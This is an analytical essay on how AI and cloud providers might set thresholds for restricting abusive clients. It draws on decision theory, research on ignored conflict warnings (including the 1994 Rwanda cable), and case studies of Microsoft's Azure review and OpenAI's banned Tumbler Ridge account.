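The ratio for the group's report should take into account that the newspaper's story was already out. It is how likely the report was to appear after that story if the abuse is real, divided by how likely it was if the abuse isn't. A group that would have repeated the story whether or not it was true adds no evidence, so its ratio is 1. If the group also obtained the ministry's internal emails, the ratio is higher. To find out which happened, reviewers have to ask each organisation where it got its information, and some will refuse to say.

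The same error can occur without a shared informant. The Early Warning Project's model already includes recent coup attempts, so a provider that starts from a country's score and then multiplies the odds because of a recent attempt may count it twice. A war can also produce several indicators, such as a jump in the army's computing bill and a rush of requests to translate intercepted calls. Both are likely in any war, even one in which the army spares civilians.

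### When a review is worth doing

Doctors have formal rules for deciding when to gather more evidence. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets out two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the higher one, the doctor treats without testing. Between them, the doctor tests and uses the result to decide whether to treat. MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* still uses this idea, defining the testing threshold as the lowest probability at which a positive result would justify treatment.

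By this logic, a review is useful only if it could change what the provider does. With a 40% threshold for suspension and a starting point of 5%, reviewers need evidence with a combined ratio of about 13. If they can read the ministry's requests, they might find both indicators above, with a combined ratio of 100. If they can see only its bills, they might find evidence with a ratio of 5 at most, which would raise the probability to 21%, too low to suspend the account. In that case the provider should skip the review and try to get better evidence, for example by asking the client for permission to inspect its work.

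At the other extreme, a provider that is 95% sure of abuse can suspend the client first and investigate afterwards, because what it finds is unlikely to bring the probability below 40%.

### Waiting for better evidence

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a provider can also wait. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) describes the organiser of a Saturday event who can cancel on Thursday or wait until Friday, when the forecast will be more accurate but cancelling will cost more. The right choice depends on the current chance of rain, the extra cost of cancelling on Friday and how much the forecast is likely to change by then.

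With the invented figures for the ministry, investigating first can produce a larger average gain than suspending immediately, even when the probability of abuse is above the 40% threshold. Suppose that probability is 50%. Suspending now averts 125 units of harm on average and causes 100, for a gain of 25. If the provider instead investigates for two weeks and learns the truth, suppose a suspension at that point would avert 240 units instead of 250. Half the time the provider finds abuse and suspends, for a gain of 140. The other half it leaves an innocent client alone, for a gain of zero, so the average gain from waiting is 70.

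This is the best argument against a trigger that fires as soon as the evidence reaches the threshold. It weakens quickly if delay makes the restriction less effective. In the example, waiting is worse than acting immediately if the later suspension would avert less than 150 units. A client can reduce its effect that much by moving its data, as the Israeli unit apparently did, or by installing a finished system on its own machines, as in Mali.

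Unlike investigators, weather forecasters also know when the next forecast will arrive and roughly how much better it will be. Even with this advantage, Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, found that planning for future forecasts saved at most 8% in examples for Norfolk and Galveston, compared with deciding each time from the current forecast alone. An investigator may learn nothing in two weeks, particularly if the client suspects something and starts hiding its work.

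The option to act later can also discourage early action. *If You Only Have a Hammer*, by Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, models a policymaker who can intervene before a conflict or try to calm it afterwards. An earlier version of the paper reports that the late option weakens the incentive to prevent conflict. Putting less effort into prevention is reasonable if the late option works, but a provider has no late option once the client is running its own system.

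A provider can sometimes suspend the account for a few days while it investigates, rather than choose immediately between cutting the client off and leaving access open. If it leaves access open, it should set a date for the decision and write down what it expects to learn by then. Otherwise it may keep postponing the decision while it waits for better evidence.

### Pricing mass killing

Many people will object that nobody can put a price on mass killing, and that it is indecent to try. Ulfelder makes the first point by contrasting mass murder, which no amount of money can repair, with natural disasters, where officials can weigh the cost of repairs against the cost of prevention.

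The formula needs only the ratio of harm to cost, not a monetary value for either. Every decision implies a judgment about that ratio, even if the provider never writes down a number. If a provider is 51% sure of abuse, could avert a quarter of the harm by suspending the client and decides against it, it has treated the harm as less than about eight times the cost of suspension. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) describes a similar trade-off between lives and costly false alarms for officials who order evacuations.

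Richardson describes a way to find the threshold without putting a price on anything. People rank the outcomes, then choose between a certain middling outcome and a gamble on the best or the worst. A provider could ask its reviewers whether they would suspend the ministry if one in ten ministries like it were tracking journalists, then repeat the question for one in five and one in three. Their threshold is the point where they switch from no to yes, and it already reflects cost, effectiveness and harm. Cautious people switch at a lower probability than a calculation of average losses would suggest, and Richardson thinks most people are cautious in this way.

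The objection is still partly right, because the answer depends on whom the provider asks. Sales staff, human rights lawyers and former political prisoners would probably switch at different points. A provider that consults only its own executives will get a threshold that reflects their priorities, however carefully it asks the question.

### Complicity

Another objection is that some help is wrong regardless of the odds or the consequences. Suppose a government asks a provider to sort a population register into people to arrest and people to kill, and could get the same work from a competitor the same day. Refusing would avert almost nothing, so $e$ is close to zero and the formula implies that the provider should go ahead. Most people would find that monstrous, and they would be right, because the fact that someone else would do it doesn't excuse taking part in murder.

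Adding a ceiling fixes this defect in the formula. The ceiling is a probability above which the provider stops helping even if its refusal changes nothing. The threshold is then the lower of $C/(eL)$ and the ceiling. A provider might set the ceiling at 90% for surveillance, and lower for help that could be used directly to select people to be killed.

But a prohibition can't entirely replace weighing probabilities. Any provider with millions of customers probably has some abusive ones, and it would have to close if it refused everyone who might be abusive. A rule against knowingly helping a killer applies when the provider is certain, or nearly certain, that a client is one, but it offers little guidance when the chance is 5%. The rule also covers only help given to the abuser, so it is a reason to close the ministry's account but not to take a translation tool away from the protesters.

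### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If $L$ is large enough, the formula seems to justify anything. Suppose a genocide would do a million times as much harm as closing a country, and closing the country would avert a tenth of the genocide's harm. The threshold would then be 0.001%. The Early Warning Project estimates that the average country's risk is more than a thousand times higher, so the provider would have to close nearly every country.

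The weak point in this argument is usually the estimate of $e$. An army can kill civilians with rifles and paper lists, so losing a language model may hardly slow it down. In the units of the earlier table, suppose a massacre does 100,000 units of harm, a hundred times as much as the ministry's surveillance. If cutting off the country does 500 units of harm and averts 1% of the harm from the massacre, the threshold is 50%. If it averts only 0.1%, cutting off the country isn't justified at any probability. Even when $L$ is large, the estimate of harm averted is only as reliable as the guess at $e$, so advocates of a drastic restriction should have to explain how it would save anyone.

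Extreme cases also depend on probabilities that nobody can check. Mass killings are too rare for forecasters to tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.01%, although the difference could reverse the decision. Cutting off a country may carry its own small chance of disaster, for instance if its army uses the model to detect incoming missiles. Considering only the remote disasters that could follow from continued service would bias the decision towards cutting the country off.

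Some extra caution is still reasonable. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) compares a decision-maker who wants the lowest average loss with one who wants to avoid very bad runs of losses. In its example, the event happens once in 30 cases and protection costs a tenth of the loss. Flagging 8% of the harmless cases gives the lowest average loss, while flagging 23% gives the best protection against extreme losses. In a case like this one, a provider that fears catastrophe more than steady small losses could therefore accept about three times as many false alarms, though it would still leave most harmless clients unrestricted.

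A provider that wants to be extra cautious should start with the least burdensome measures. If abuse would cause 100,000 units of harm, a review that imposes a burden of 2 units and prevents 0.1% of the harm is worth doing once the probability of abuse reaches 2%.

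## Why do accurate warnings go unheeded?

A provider can calculate the right threshold for suspending a client and still do nothing when the evidence crosses it. Suppose the employee who noticed the security ministry's location requests tells her manager that there is an 84% chance of abuse. He believes her and forwards her message to the legal department, but doesn't follow up. Researchers call this failure to act on an accurate warning the warning-response gap. They have studied it mostly in governments, because wars and genocides lead to inquiries that make internal records available.

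### Four explanations

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argues that signals, which point to a particular danger, are hard to pick out from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. American officials had plenty of signals before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, but they also had a mass of evidence that pointed to other targets or to no attack. The signals stood out only after the attack. On her account, a warning can fail without anybody being careless or dishonest.

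Richard Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that leaders are mostly to blame because they often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and that no redesign can eliminate the problem. The usual reforms include devil's advocates, worst-case analysis and new incentives for analysts. Leaders have no time for some of these, and others create new problems while solving old ones.

A trigger is a reform of this kind, so Betts's pessimism applies to it too. It may apply a little less, because a trigger settles the response in advance. But somebody still has to judge whether the evidence meets the threshold, and a reluctant executive can insist that it doesn't.

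Writing for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict in the 1990s, Alexander George and Jane Holl argued that a leader may look for reasons to doubt a correct warning because accepting it would force a difficult and unwelcome choice, such as whether to send troops. If they are right, better evidence may achieve little, since someone who dreads the choice can always ask for more.

*Warning about War* (2019), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer had noticed how often people claim after a disaster that those in power ignored excellent warnings, and he wondered whether the warnings had really been that good. The book compares how the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security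 and Cooperation in Europe received warnings from officials, journalists and campaign groups about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

The book's theory chapter, *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, distinguishes three claims that a warning can contain: what is likely to happen, why the recipient should care, and what the recipient can do. An employee who reports only that the ministry is tracking journalists makes the first claim and leaves her manager to work out the other two. The chapter also argues against judging a warning only by whether somebody prevented the violence, because the warning may have persuaded its readers even if their response failed.

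Earlier researchers had counted too many documents as warnings, according to the concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*. Most reports on foreign countries didn't present themselves as warnings, or their authors hedged so heavily that a busy reader could miss the point. The chapter names six factors that mattered most:

- how hard the case was to diagnose
- how much the recipient had at stake politically in the country
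- the ability and credibility of the officials who warned
- whether a few credible outsiders took up the cause
- how many other issues competed for attention
- the recipient's existing policy biases

Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, adds that the most effective warners usually had a good track record and were willing to risk their careers. They also usually knew the decision-makers personally, shared their political outlook and understood their worries. One of the most successful warnings the team found described the suffering a conflict would cause, but also how it would upset evangelical Christians and might lead to lost votes.

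If personal trust and a shared outlook decide who gets a hearing, a junior employee or a foreign activist can be right and still be ignored, which should worry anyone who designs a trigger. Political will also seems to matter more than the theory allows, because political stakes and policy biases sound a lot like political will. And with six factors and only four conflicts, it's hard to say how much each factor contributed.

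### The cable from Kigali

In January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, a Canadian general, commanded a UN peacekeeping force of about 2,500 in Rwanda. Its job was to supervise a peace agreement between the government, dominated by politicians from the Hutu majority, and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army drawn mainly from the Tutsi minority.

Dallaire's cable, *Request for Protection of Informant* (1994), reached New York on the evening of 10 January. A man who trained the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia, had told the peacekeepers that the militia had prepared 1,700 men in army camps and scattered them around the capital, Kigali, in groups of 40. He had orders to register every Tutsi in the city, and he suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. The militia also hoped to provoke Belgian peacekeepers into using force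 and then kill some of them, so that Belgium would withdraw its troops.

The informant offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons if the UN protected him and his family. Dallaire said he intended to act within 36 hours and asked for guidance only on how to protect the man. He admitted that the informant's sudden change of heart troubled him and that the offer might be a trap.

Dallaire addressed the cable to Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser. According to the independent inquiry the UN published in 1999, Baril shared it with Kofi Annan, then head of UN peacekeeping; Iqbal Riza, Annan's deputy; and Hedi Annabi, who ran the Africa section. They did not brief the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, or the Security Council.

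The National Security Archive (2014), a research institute at George Washington University, reports that Riza drafted two replies, both sent in Annan's name. The first, sent that evening, forbade any action, even reconnaissance, until headquarters gave guidance. Dallaire's civilian superior, Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, answered that the politician who had introduced the informant had total confidence in him, and that the informant would have to hand out the weapons within 48 hours.

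In the second reply, Riza rejected the raid as beyond the mission's mandate. He wrote that the priority was to avoid anything that "might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions". He told Dallaire and Booh-Booh to inform the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States, and to take the information to Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, whose party ran the militia.

Habyarimana denied all knowledge, promised to investigate and never reported back. The president of his party seemed unnerved and reportedly ordered the militia to distribute its weapons faster. Similarly, a provider that asks a suspected client to explain its work could prompt the client to speed up any abuse.

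The informant showed peacekeepers several weapons stores anyway, including one with more than 100 automatic rifles. After they told him on 20 January that the UN would not give him asylum, he refused to show them the lists of Tutsi he claimed to have compiled. He disappeared in February.

On 6 April somebody shot down Habyarimana's plane, and the genocide, which killed about 800,000 people, began within hours. Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers the next day, and Belgium withdrew its troops, as the informant had said the militia wanted.

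The officials in New York had reasons to be cautious. UN and American troops had died in Somalia in 1993, and nobody wanted that to happen again. The Security Council had also removed the recovery of weapons from the mandate that Boutros-Ghali proposed. The United Nations inquiry therefore didn't fault headquarters for ruling out the raid. But the inquiry found it "incomprehensible" that officials failed to follow up the informant's claims, and it thought they should have told the Council that the mandate was too weak. Officials could have kept up the pressure on Habyarimana and briefed the Council without risking any soldier's life.

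### Persuasion or will?

Most of the documents that historians cite as warnings about Rwanda contained no warning, according to the book's Rwanda chapter, *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019). Dallaire's cable did contain one, but its subject line concerned the informant's protection, and it didn't mention extermination until the sixth paragraph. Dallaire was also inconsistent afterwards. On 2 March he told the same ambassadors that he discounted suggestions of an ethnic motive behind the recent killings in Kigali.

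Other scholars put more weight on political will. Walter Dorn and Jonathan Matloff argue in *Preventing the Bloodbath* that the UN already had a force in Rwanda and the beginnings of an intelligence capability, and could have built up both if its members had wanted to. In *Rwanda 1994*, Tripodi (2025) calls the genocide preventable and blames a failure of leadership.

Events after 6 April support those who blame a lack of will. By 21 April everyone on the Security Council knew about the massacres, and the Council voted to shrink the force. Some governments then avoided the word "genocide" because, the inquiry concluded, they didn't want to act. A better-written cable would not have changed that. In January, though, the evidence was ambiguous enough that a clearer warning could have made some difference, if only by reaching the Council. Unclear warnings and unwillingness to act can both matter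 in one case, so a provider that improves its warnings shouldn't assume it has dealt with its executives' reluctance to act.

### Overload

According to the encyclopedia entry *January 11, 1994, Cable of General Dallaire to UN Headquarters*, Annan and Riza first said that they didn't remember the cable, and later that they had received too much information to realise its significance. The second explanation would fit Wohlstetter's theory, but it's hard to believe. They answered within hours, and the inquiry took the caution of their replies as evidence that they had understood the cable's significance.

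There is better evidence of overload from the United States. For *Early Warning*, a 2008 chapter published by the United States Institute of Peace, the Genocide Prevention Task Force asked current and former officials about a classified list of countries at risk of atrocities. Intelligence analysts had issued the list every quarter since 1999, yet several officials couldn't recall seeing or even hearing of it. Many who did know it considered it fairly accurate, but most said they rarely learned anything new from it.

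Sending warnings earlier can make overload worse. De Franco, who studied seven escalating conflicts between 2008 and 2018, points out in the collection by Zapata and colleagues that a warning can arrive too early to be useful to someone already busy with current crises. An executive dealing with a data breach this afternoon will probably put off reading about a ministry that might become abusive next year.

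### Distrust of the source

UN officers in Kigali had no unit that could evaluate intelligence, so they sent the informant's reports to Belgian military intelligence. Its Rwanda analyst, Major Hock, considered the informant a deserter and therefore unreliable. On 2 February Hock dismissed the information about weapons stores, about three weeks after peacekeepers had seen some of the weapons. The French embassy found the informant's account plausible but suspected that opponents of President Habyarimana might be using the informant to discredit him.

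These doubts had some basis. The National Security Archive found that the informant had lied about receiving commando training, and that the militia's leaders suspected him of selling their weapons for his own profit. The international tribunal for Rwanda later confirmed that the army had armed and trained the militia. But it wasn't convinced that the army had done so to carry out an extermination rather than to fight another war with the RPF, and it doubted that the informant had been ordered to register every Tutsi.

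People who know about a planned crime from the inside are often compromised themselves, so trusting only respectable sources would exclude many of the best-informed ones. It makes more sense to ask which of their claims somebody can check. Nobody could verify the extermination plan in January, but a peacekeeper went and looked at the rifles. Reviewers could likewise check a dismissed contractor's accusations against the ministry by looking for the requests he describes.

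### No action on offer, and nobody in charge

Meyer advises warners to include steps that the recipient can take at once. He thinks the epidemic model from Imperial College London made such an impression in 2020 partly because it showed how many people might die under each policy. But an unrealistic proposal can backfire. In *How to warn* (2016), Meyer and Otto recommend that organisations without credible proposals concentrate on good reporting to protect their reputation.

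Detailed, short-term warnings also seem to prompt action more easily than broad ones. *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (Proctor, 2025) reviews a book of 16 case studies that generally support this finding. But one case shows that broad warnings can help governments prepare. Officials had heard general warnings that hostile states might acquire sensitive technology by buying companies. A legal framework for blocking such sales was already in place when a firm with Russian connections tried to buy a company called Bergen, so the government could intervene when specific warnings about that sale arrived. A country's risk score could similarly give a provider reason to prepare a response before any client there has done anything wrong.

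Dallaire proposed an action, but he and UN headquarters disagreed about whether he had the authority to take it. The previous November he had sent headquarters draft rules that allowed his troops to use force against ethnic killings. Headquarters never formally replied, and Baril later told the inquiry that headquarters had no procedure for approving such drafts. Dallaire reasonably took the silence as consent, while another senior officer in the mission ignored the rules as unrealistic.

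Companies also have a gap between warning and action, according to an essay in The Cipher Brief by a former US intelligence officer who now works for a large corporation. Analysts are done once they deliver a warning, executives step in when they have a decision to make, and nobody is responsible for turning the warning into a decision. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, likewise blames vague mandates, institutions that work in isolation and unclear triggers for the weak response to recent conflict forecasts.

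The essay in The Cipher Brief also describes a success. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the officer's corporate team forecast the start of the war to within a day, and the company moved its people in time. The officer has an interest in telling this story, but The Wall Street Journal documented the team's work. The case shows that a company can act on an uncertain warning. But this company was protecting its own people and property, whereas a security ministry's victims are strangers to its AI provider.

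### What gets lost on the way up

A warning usually passes through several people before it reaches someone who can act, and each of them may shorten or soften it. In August 1993 the UN published a report by its investigator Waly Bacre Ndiaye, who had found massacres of Tutsi in Rwanda and raised the question of genocide. Nobody told Roméo Dallaire about the report while he was planning the UN peacekeeping mission there. He later told a UN inquiry that he would have reconsidered how many troops he needed if he had known of it.

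The planners estimated that the mission needed 4,500 troops. UN officials cut this to 2,548 before the Security Council saw a proposal, because they expected the Council to refuse more. In March 1994 the mission asked for 48 more military observers in a draft report to the Council, but the request was missing from the final version. Because of these changes, the Council never had to refuse what the people in the field thought they needed.

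Office culture can also weaken a warning. De Franco notes that a legalistic organisation may discourage its analysts from writing "genocide" even when the word is accurate. Probabilities are just as easy to lose. The employee's 84% could become "a significant concern" in her manager's summary and "some open questions" in the chief executive's briefing, neither of which can be compared with a threshold.

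### Reasons to disbelieve

Acting on a false warning can damage a career, usually more than ignoring a correct one does. The essay in The Cipher Brief argues that an official who acts and is wrong suffers visible, personal consequences. If the official does nothing and disaster follows, predecessors, colleagues and the institution share the blame. Similarly, a manager who wrongly suspends a ministry will have to explain the lost contract, but nobody may ever learn that he left an abusive one alone.

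People may also avoid warnings because it is easier to defend not knowing about a problem than knowing and doing nothing. The Genocide Prevention Task Force reports in USIP's *Early Warning* that parts of the US government actively resisted learning about atrocities, and that many officials wanted to shield their superiors from the knowledge. The Nigerian scholar Victor Okorie gives an extreme example in the collection by Zapata and colleagues. During Nigeria's civil war, he writes, Britain sent a team to assess the killing of Igbo people, and the team wrote its report in Lagos without visiting the Igbo region. Okorie attributes this to Britain's interest in the war, though some scholars partly agree with the team's findings.

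Evidence that prevention returns more than it costs doesn't remove these incentives, because the person who approves the spending doesn't receive the return. Monnier and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that each dollar spent on preventing conflict returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had one, but they find that governments and donors typically demand more data and certainty before they act.

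### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

People may tolerate more false alarms than the villagers did in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Tornado warnings provide the best data on this, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and most are false.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. The study measured actual harm, but it couldn't observe whether the victims had heard the warnings and ignored them.

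Survey results conflict on whether people are less likely to act on warnings where false alarms are more common. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with a higher rate of false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that neither a county's actual rate of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people would take shelter. Respondents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and surprisingly, those who believed more of them were false were more likely to respond.

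Fatigue is therefore plausible but not certain, and even the largest of these estimates is far from the total indifference in the fable. Fatigue could be worse inside a provider. Residents hear a few warnings a year and seem to have little idea how many were false, whereas a reviewer who closes 20 harmless cases a day knows how each one turned out. Sheltering from a tornado also takes a family less than an hour, while a manager who suspends a ministry could lose his biggest customer.

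One bad experience may matter more than a long record. Meyer suggests that some European officials underestimated the coronavirus in early 2020 partly because many people remembered Britain being accused of overreacting to the 2009 swine flu, which was much milder than expected.

Worry about fatigue also affects the people who give warnings. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* models a public agency, such as the World Health Organization, that has to choose between getting a proper response to today's threat and protecting its reputation for the next one. But according to the Genocide Prevention Task Force, people whose job is to warn can protect themselves by warning about everything, which makes each warning easier to discount.

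Buyers of warning systems may not notice until too late that a system produces too many false alarms. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants said how much they would pay for warning signals of varying quality. When the danger was rare, they didn't reduce their offers enough for signals that produced more costly false alarms. They seemed to treat a false alarm and a missed danger as the same kind of error. A provider that chose its abuse detector this way could easily end up with one that overwhelms its reviewers with false alarms.

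### The problem of hindsight

Nearly all of this evidence comes from disasters that happened. Suppose officials receive 200 warnings as alarming as Dallaire's, ignore them all, and ten come true. Historians study the ten disasters, find an ignored warning before each, and conclude that officials disregard excellent intelligence. They have no reason to examine the other 190 warnings. An official who had read all 200 would have found that 95% were wrong.

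Some of the successes are missing as well, because a prevented attack looks like a false alarm. *Early Warning of Armed Conflict* observes that researchers also apply different standards when they look back, so they often can't agree on whether anyone gave a warning. The Rwanda tribunal avoided one common mistake when it held that the informant's predictions didn't become reliable evidence in January just because some came true in April.

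Hindsight also affects judgments about Ukraine. Governments held back their toughest sanctions until Russian troops crossed the border, which the essay in The Cipher Brief counts as a failure to act. But sanctions can deter an invasion only while they are still a threat, so waiting may have been a deliberate choice that turned out badly.

The objection doesn't excuse everyone who ignores a warning, since even a warning that is probably false can justify a response that takes little effort. It is fair to judge officials by whether they responded sensibly to what they knew at the time, and in Rwanda the UN's failure to follow up looks bad even by that standard.

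*Warning about War* addresses the problem of hindsight, but its design only partly avoids it. It compares how different governments and organisations received warnings about the same conflict, which helps explain why some listened more than others. But all four conflicts it studies broke out, so the comparison can't show how the same recipients treated warnings that proved wrong.

A fair test would record warnings before anyone knew whether they were correct. Researchers would define in advance what counts as a warning, then log each one as it arrived, along with its source, stated probability, proposed action and the recipient's response. Years later, they would compare how often recipients acted on correct warnings and on false ones. If recipients acted on 40% of the correct warnings and 10% of the false ones, they would be distinguishing between them fairly well, even though they missed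 most of the real cases. If they acted on 20% of each, they would be doing no better than chance at telling them apart.

To separate the causes, researchers would also have to vary one factor at a time. In an exercise, they could give officials the same warning under the name of a trusted colleague or an unknown activist, or send it on a quiet day or a busy one. They would still struggle to count the disasters warnings prevented. Mass killings are so rare that governments would need decades to collect enough cases. A large AI provider could collect enough cases of client abuse much sooner if it kept the warnings its staff dismissed and later investigated a random sample of them.

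## What did Microsoft and OpenAI do with the warnings they had?

Technology companies rarely publish what they did with a warning about a customer. Microsoft had to explain what it did after journalists found out what an Israeli intelligence unit was storing on its servers. OpenAI had to do the same after a user it had banned went on to kill eight people. Both explanations have gaps, and OpenAI's is being challenged in dozens of lawsuits, but they are detailed enough to show much of who knew what and when.

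### The Israeli military on Microsoft's servers

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | The Guardian and the Associated Press report that the Israeli military has greatly increased its use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services since October 2023 |
| April 2025 | Two employees disrupt Microsoft's 50th-anniversary event in protest and lose their jobs |
| May 2025 | Microsoft announces that it has found no evidence of harm |
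| 6 August 2025 | The Guardian reports that Unit 8200 keeps Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure |
| 15 August 2025 | Microsoft opens a second review |
| 25 September 2025 | Microsoft cuts off some of the unit's services |
| June 2026 | Microsoft publishes a final summary and five follow-up measures |

The first warnings were broad. Journalists had shown that Israel's military was buying a lot more from Microsoft during the war in Gaza, and employees feared that the military was using Microsoft's services to choose targets. In its May statement, Microsoft (2025) said it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it didn't name. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the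 terms of service.

A clean result is more reassuring if the review was likely to find any abuse that existed. Suppose an outsider had thought there was a 50% chance that the ministry was breaking the terms. If the review would have caught abuse nine times out of ten, a clean result should lower that probability to about 9%. If the review would have caught abuse only one time in five, the probability should fall only to about 44%.

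Microsoft's review was probably closer to the second kind. The company admitted that it can't see how customers use its software on their own machines. It also can't see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies run, so the review covered neither. The files on Azure were on Microsoft's own servers, but the company had promised customers that it wouldn't read them. Its reviewers could therefore learn what the military bought and what Microsoft's staff knew about it, but not what the military stored.

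### What the Guardian added

Several people who knew what was in the files told the Guardian that the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper also reported that the unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021 to discuss moving intelligence material to Azure. Microsoft said it hadn't known that the material included civilians' phone calls.

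This warning was much easier to act on than the earlier ones. It named a unit, a service and a type of data, and Microsoft's terms plainly prohibited the use it described. Investigators could establish mass surveillance just by showing that the recordings were on Azure, whereas to show that the military had used Azure to harm people, they would have had to connect a file to an air strike or an arrest.

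Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from a consultancy. The investigators still didn't open the military's files. Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had examined the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. They found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

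All of that evidence came from Microsoft's own records, and some of it presumably existed during the first review. But a large storage bill looks much the same whether the customer is storing backups or a population's phone calls. The Guardian's sources gave investigators a reason to look at one unit's storage in one country, and an explanation to test against what they found. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources outside Microsoft had information the company couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments.

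Another possibility is that some employees knew more than they told the first reviewers. One of Microsoft's later measures is to review how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States. Employees cleared by a foreign military for secret work may not be free to tell headquarters what that work is. Microsoft hasn't said that this happened in Israel, but its inclusion of this measure suggests that clearances played some part.

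### How Microsoft decided

Microsoft acted before it had proof. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company found evidence consistent with the allegations and decided to disable certain subscriptions. It then gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of those services had complied with the terms. Microsoft doesn't report what the ministry answered, who made the decision or how sure they were.

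Asking the customer to justify itself makes sense for a provider that won't read content. The customer knows what is in its files and can reveal as much as it needs to, while the provider keeps its promise not to read other customers' files. That promise is worth keeping because hospitals and newspapers also store confidential files on Azure, and they would have good reason to leave if Microsoft opened files whenever somebody made an accusation. A contract could also let an independent inspector, agreed on by both sides in advance, examine a suspected client's data.

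Microsoft can consider a customer's purpose when the customer has to make a special request. In the weeks after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. The phone archive apparently needed no such approval, because storage is an ordinary product and customers can buy more without saying why.

The cut-off came 41 days after the second review began, 50 days after the Guardian's story and about eight months after the first press reports. Fifty days is fairly quick for a company dealing with a national military, but it was too slow to stop the unit from moving the archive, which apparently happened within days of the story. Microsoft could have required the ministry to leave the data in place while Covington worked, but it could not easily have enforced that without suspending the account.

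### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft published its five follow-up measures nine months after the cut-off:

- a stronger human rights review before it signs national-security contracts
- the review of security clearances
- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security, in light of new information such as a change in the work or an "intervening event"
- more guidance for employees on what the policies mean and when to raise a question
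- a channel called Trusted Technology Review, where employees can report concerns anonymously

The third measure is the most relevant to triggers. Microsoft says it is developing ways to track changes around the world so it can tell customers how its principles apply to "new political circumstances" or to changes in sensitive projects. Its human rights team will also "reexamine triggers for added due diligence" and set out clearer ways to escalate concerns. Microsoft could therefore review a contract that looked harmless in 2021 again after a war began.

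However, these triggers only start a review, and Microsoft hasn't published them. An outsider can't tell whether a coup would count, how soon the review would have to start, or what finding would require Microsoft to restrict the customer. The plan is better than checking a contract once, but it leaves the decision to restrict a customer to the judgment of whoever is in charge.

The reporting channel might have helped if an employee knew about the archive. The Guardian's sources outside the company couldn't have used it, because it is open only to employees. A provider that can't read its clients' files depends heavily on outsiders to report abuse, so it needs a way for a soldier, a contractor or a victim to reach its investigators without going through a newspaper.

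Employees who had protested thought the cut-off was too narrow. Their group, No Azure for Apartheid, called it an unprecedented win but objected that most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military was continuing. The summary confirms that Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. It gives only a few paragraphs to the findings and doesn't specify which parts of the Guardian's report the investigators couldn't confirm.

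### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

The OpenAI case concerns one person and a report to police. OpenAI had already closed the account, so its staff weren't debating whether to cut off access. The case is still useful here because OpenAI, unlike Microsoft, could read the content, had a detector that worked, and had a threshold for the next step.

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the conversations. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to tell Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account the same month.

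On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant and then herself. That makes eight victims and nine deaths, though some reports, such as Futurism (2026), include her among the eight.

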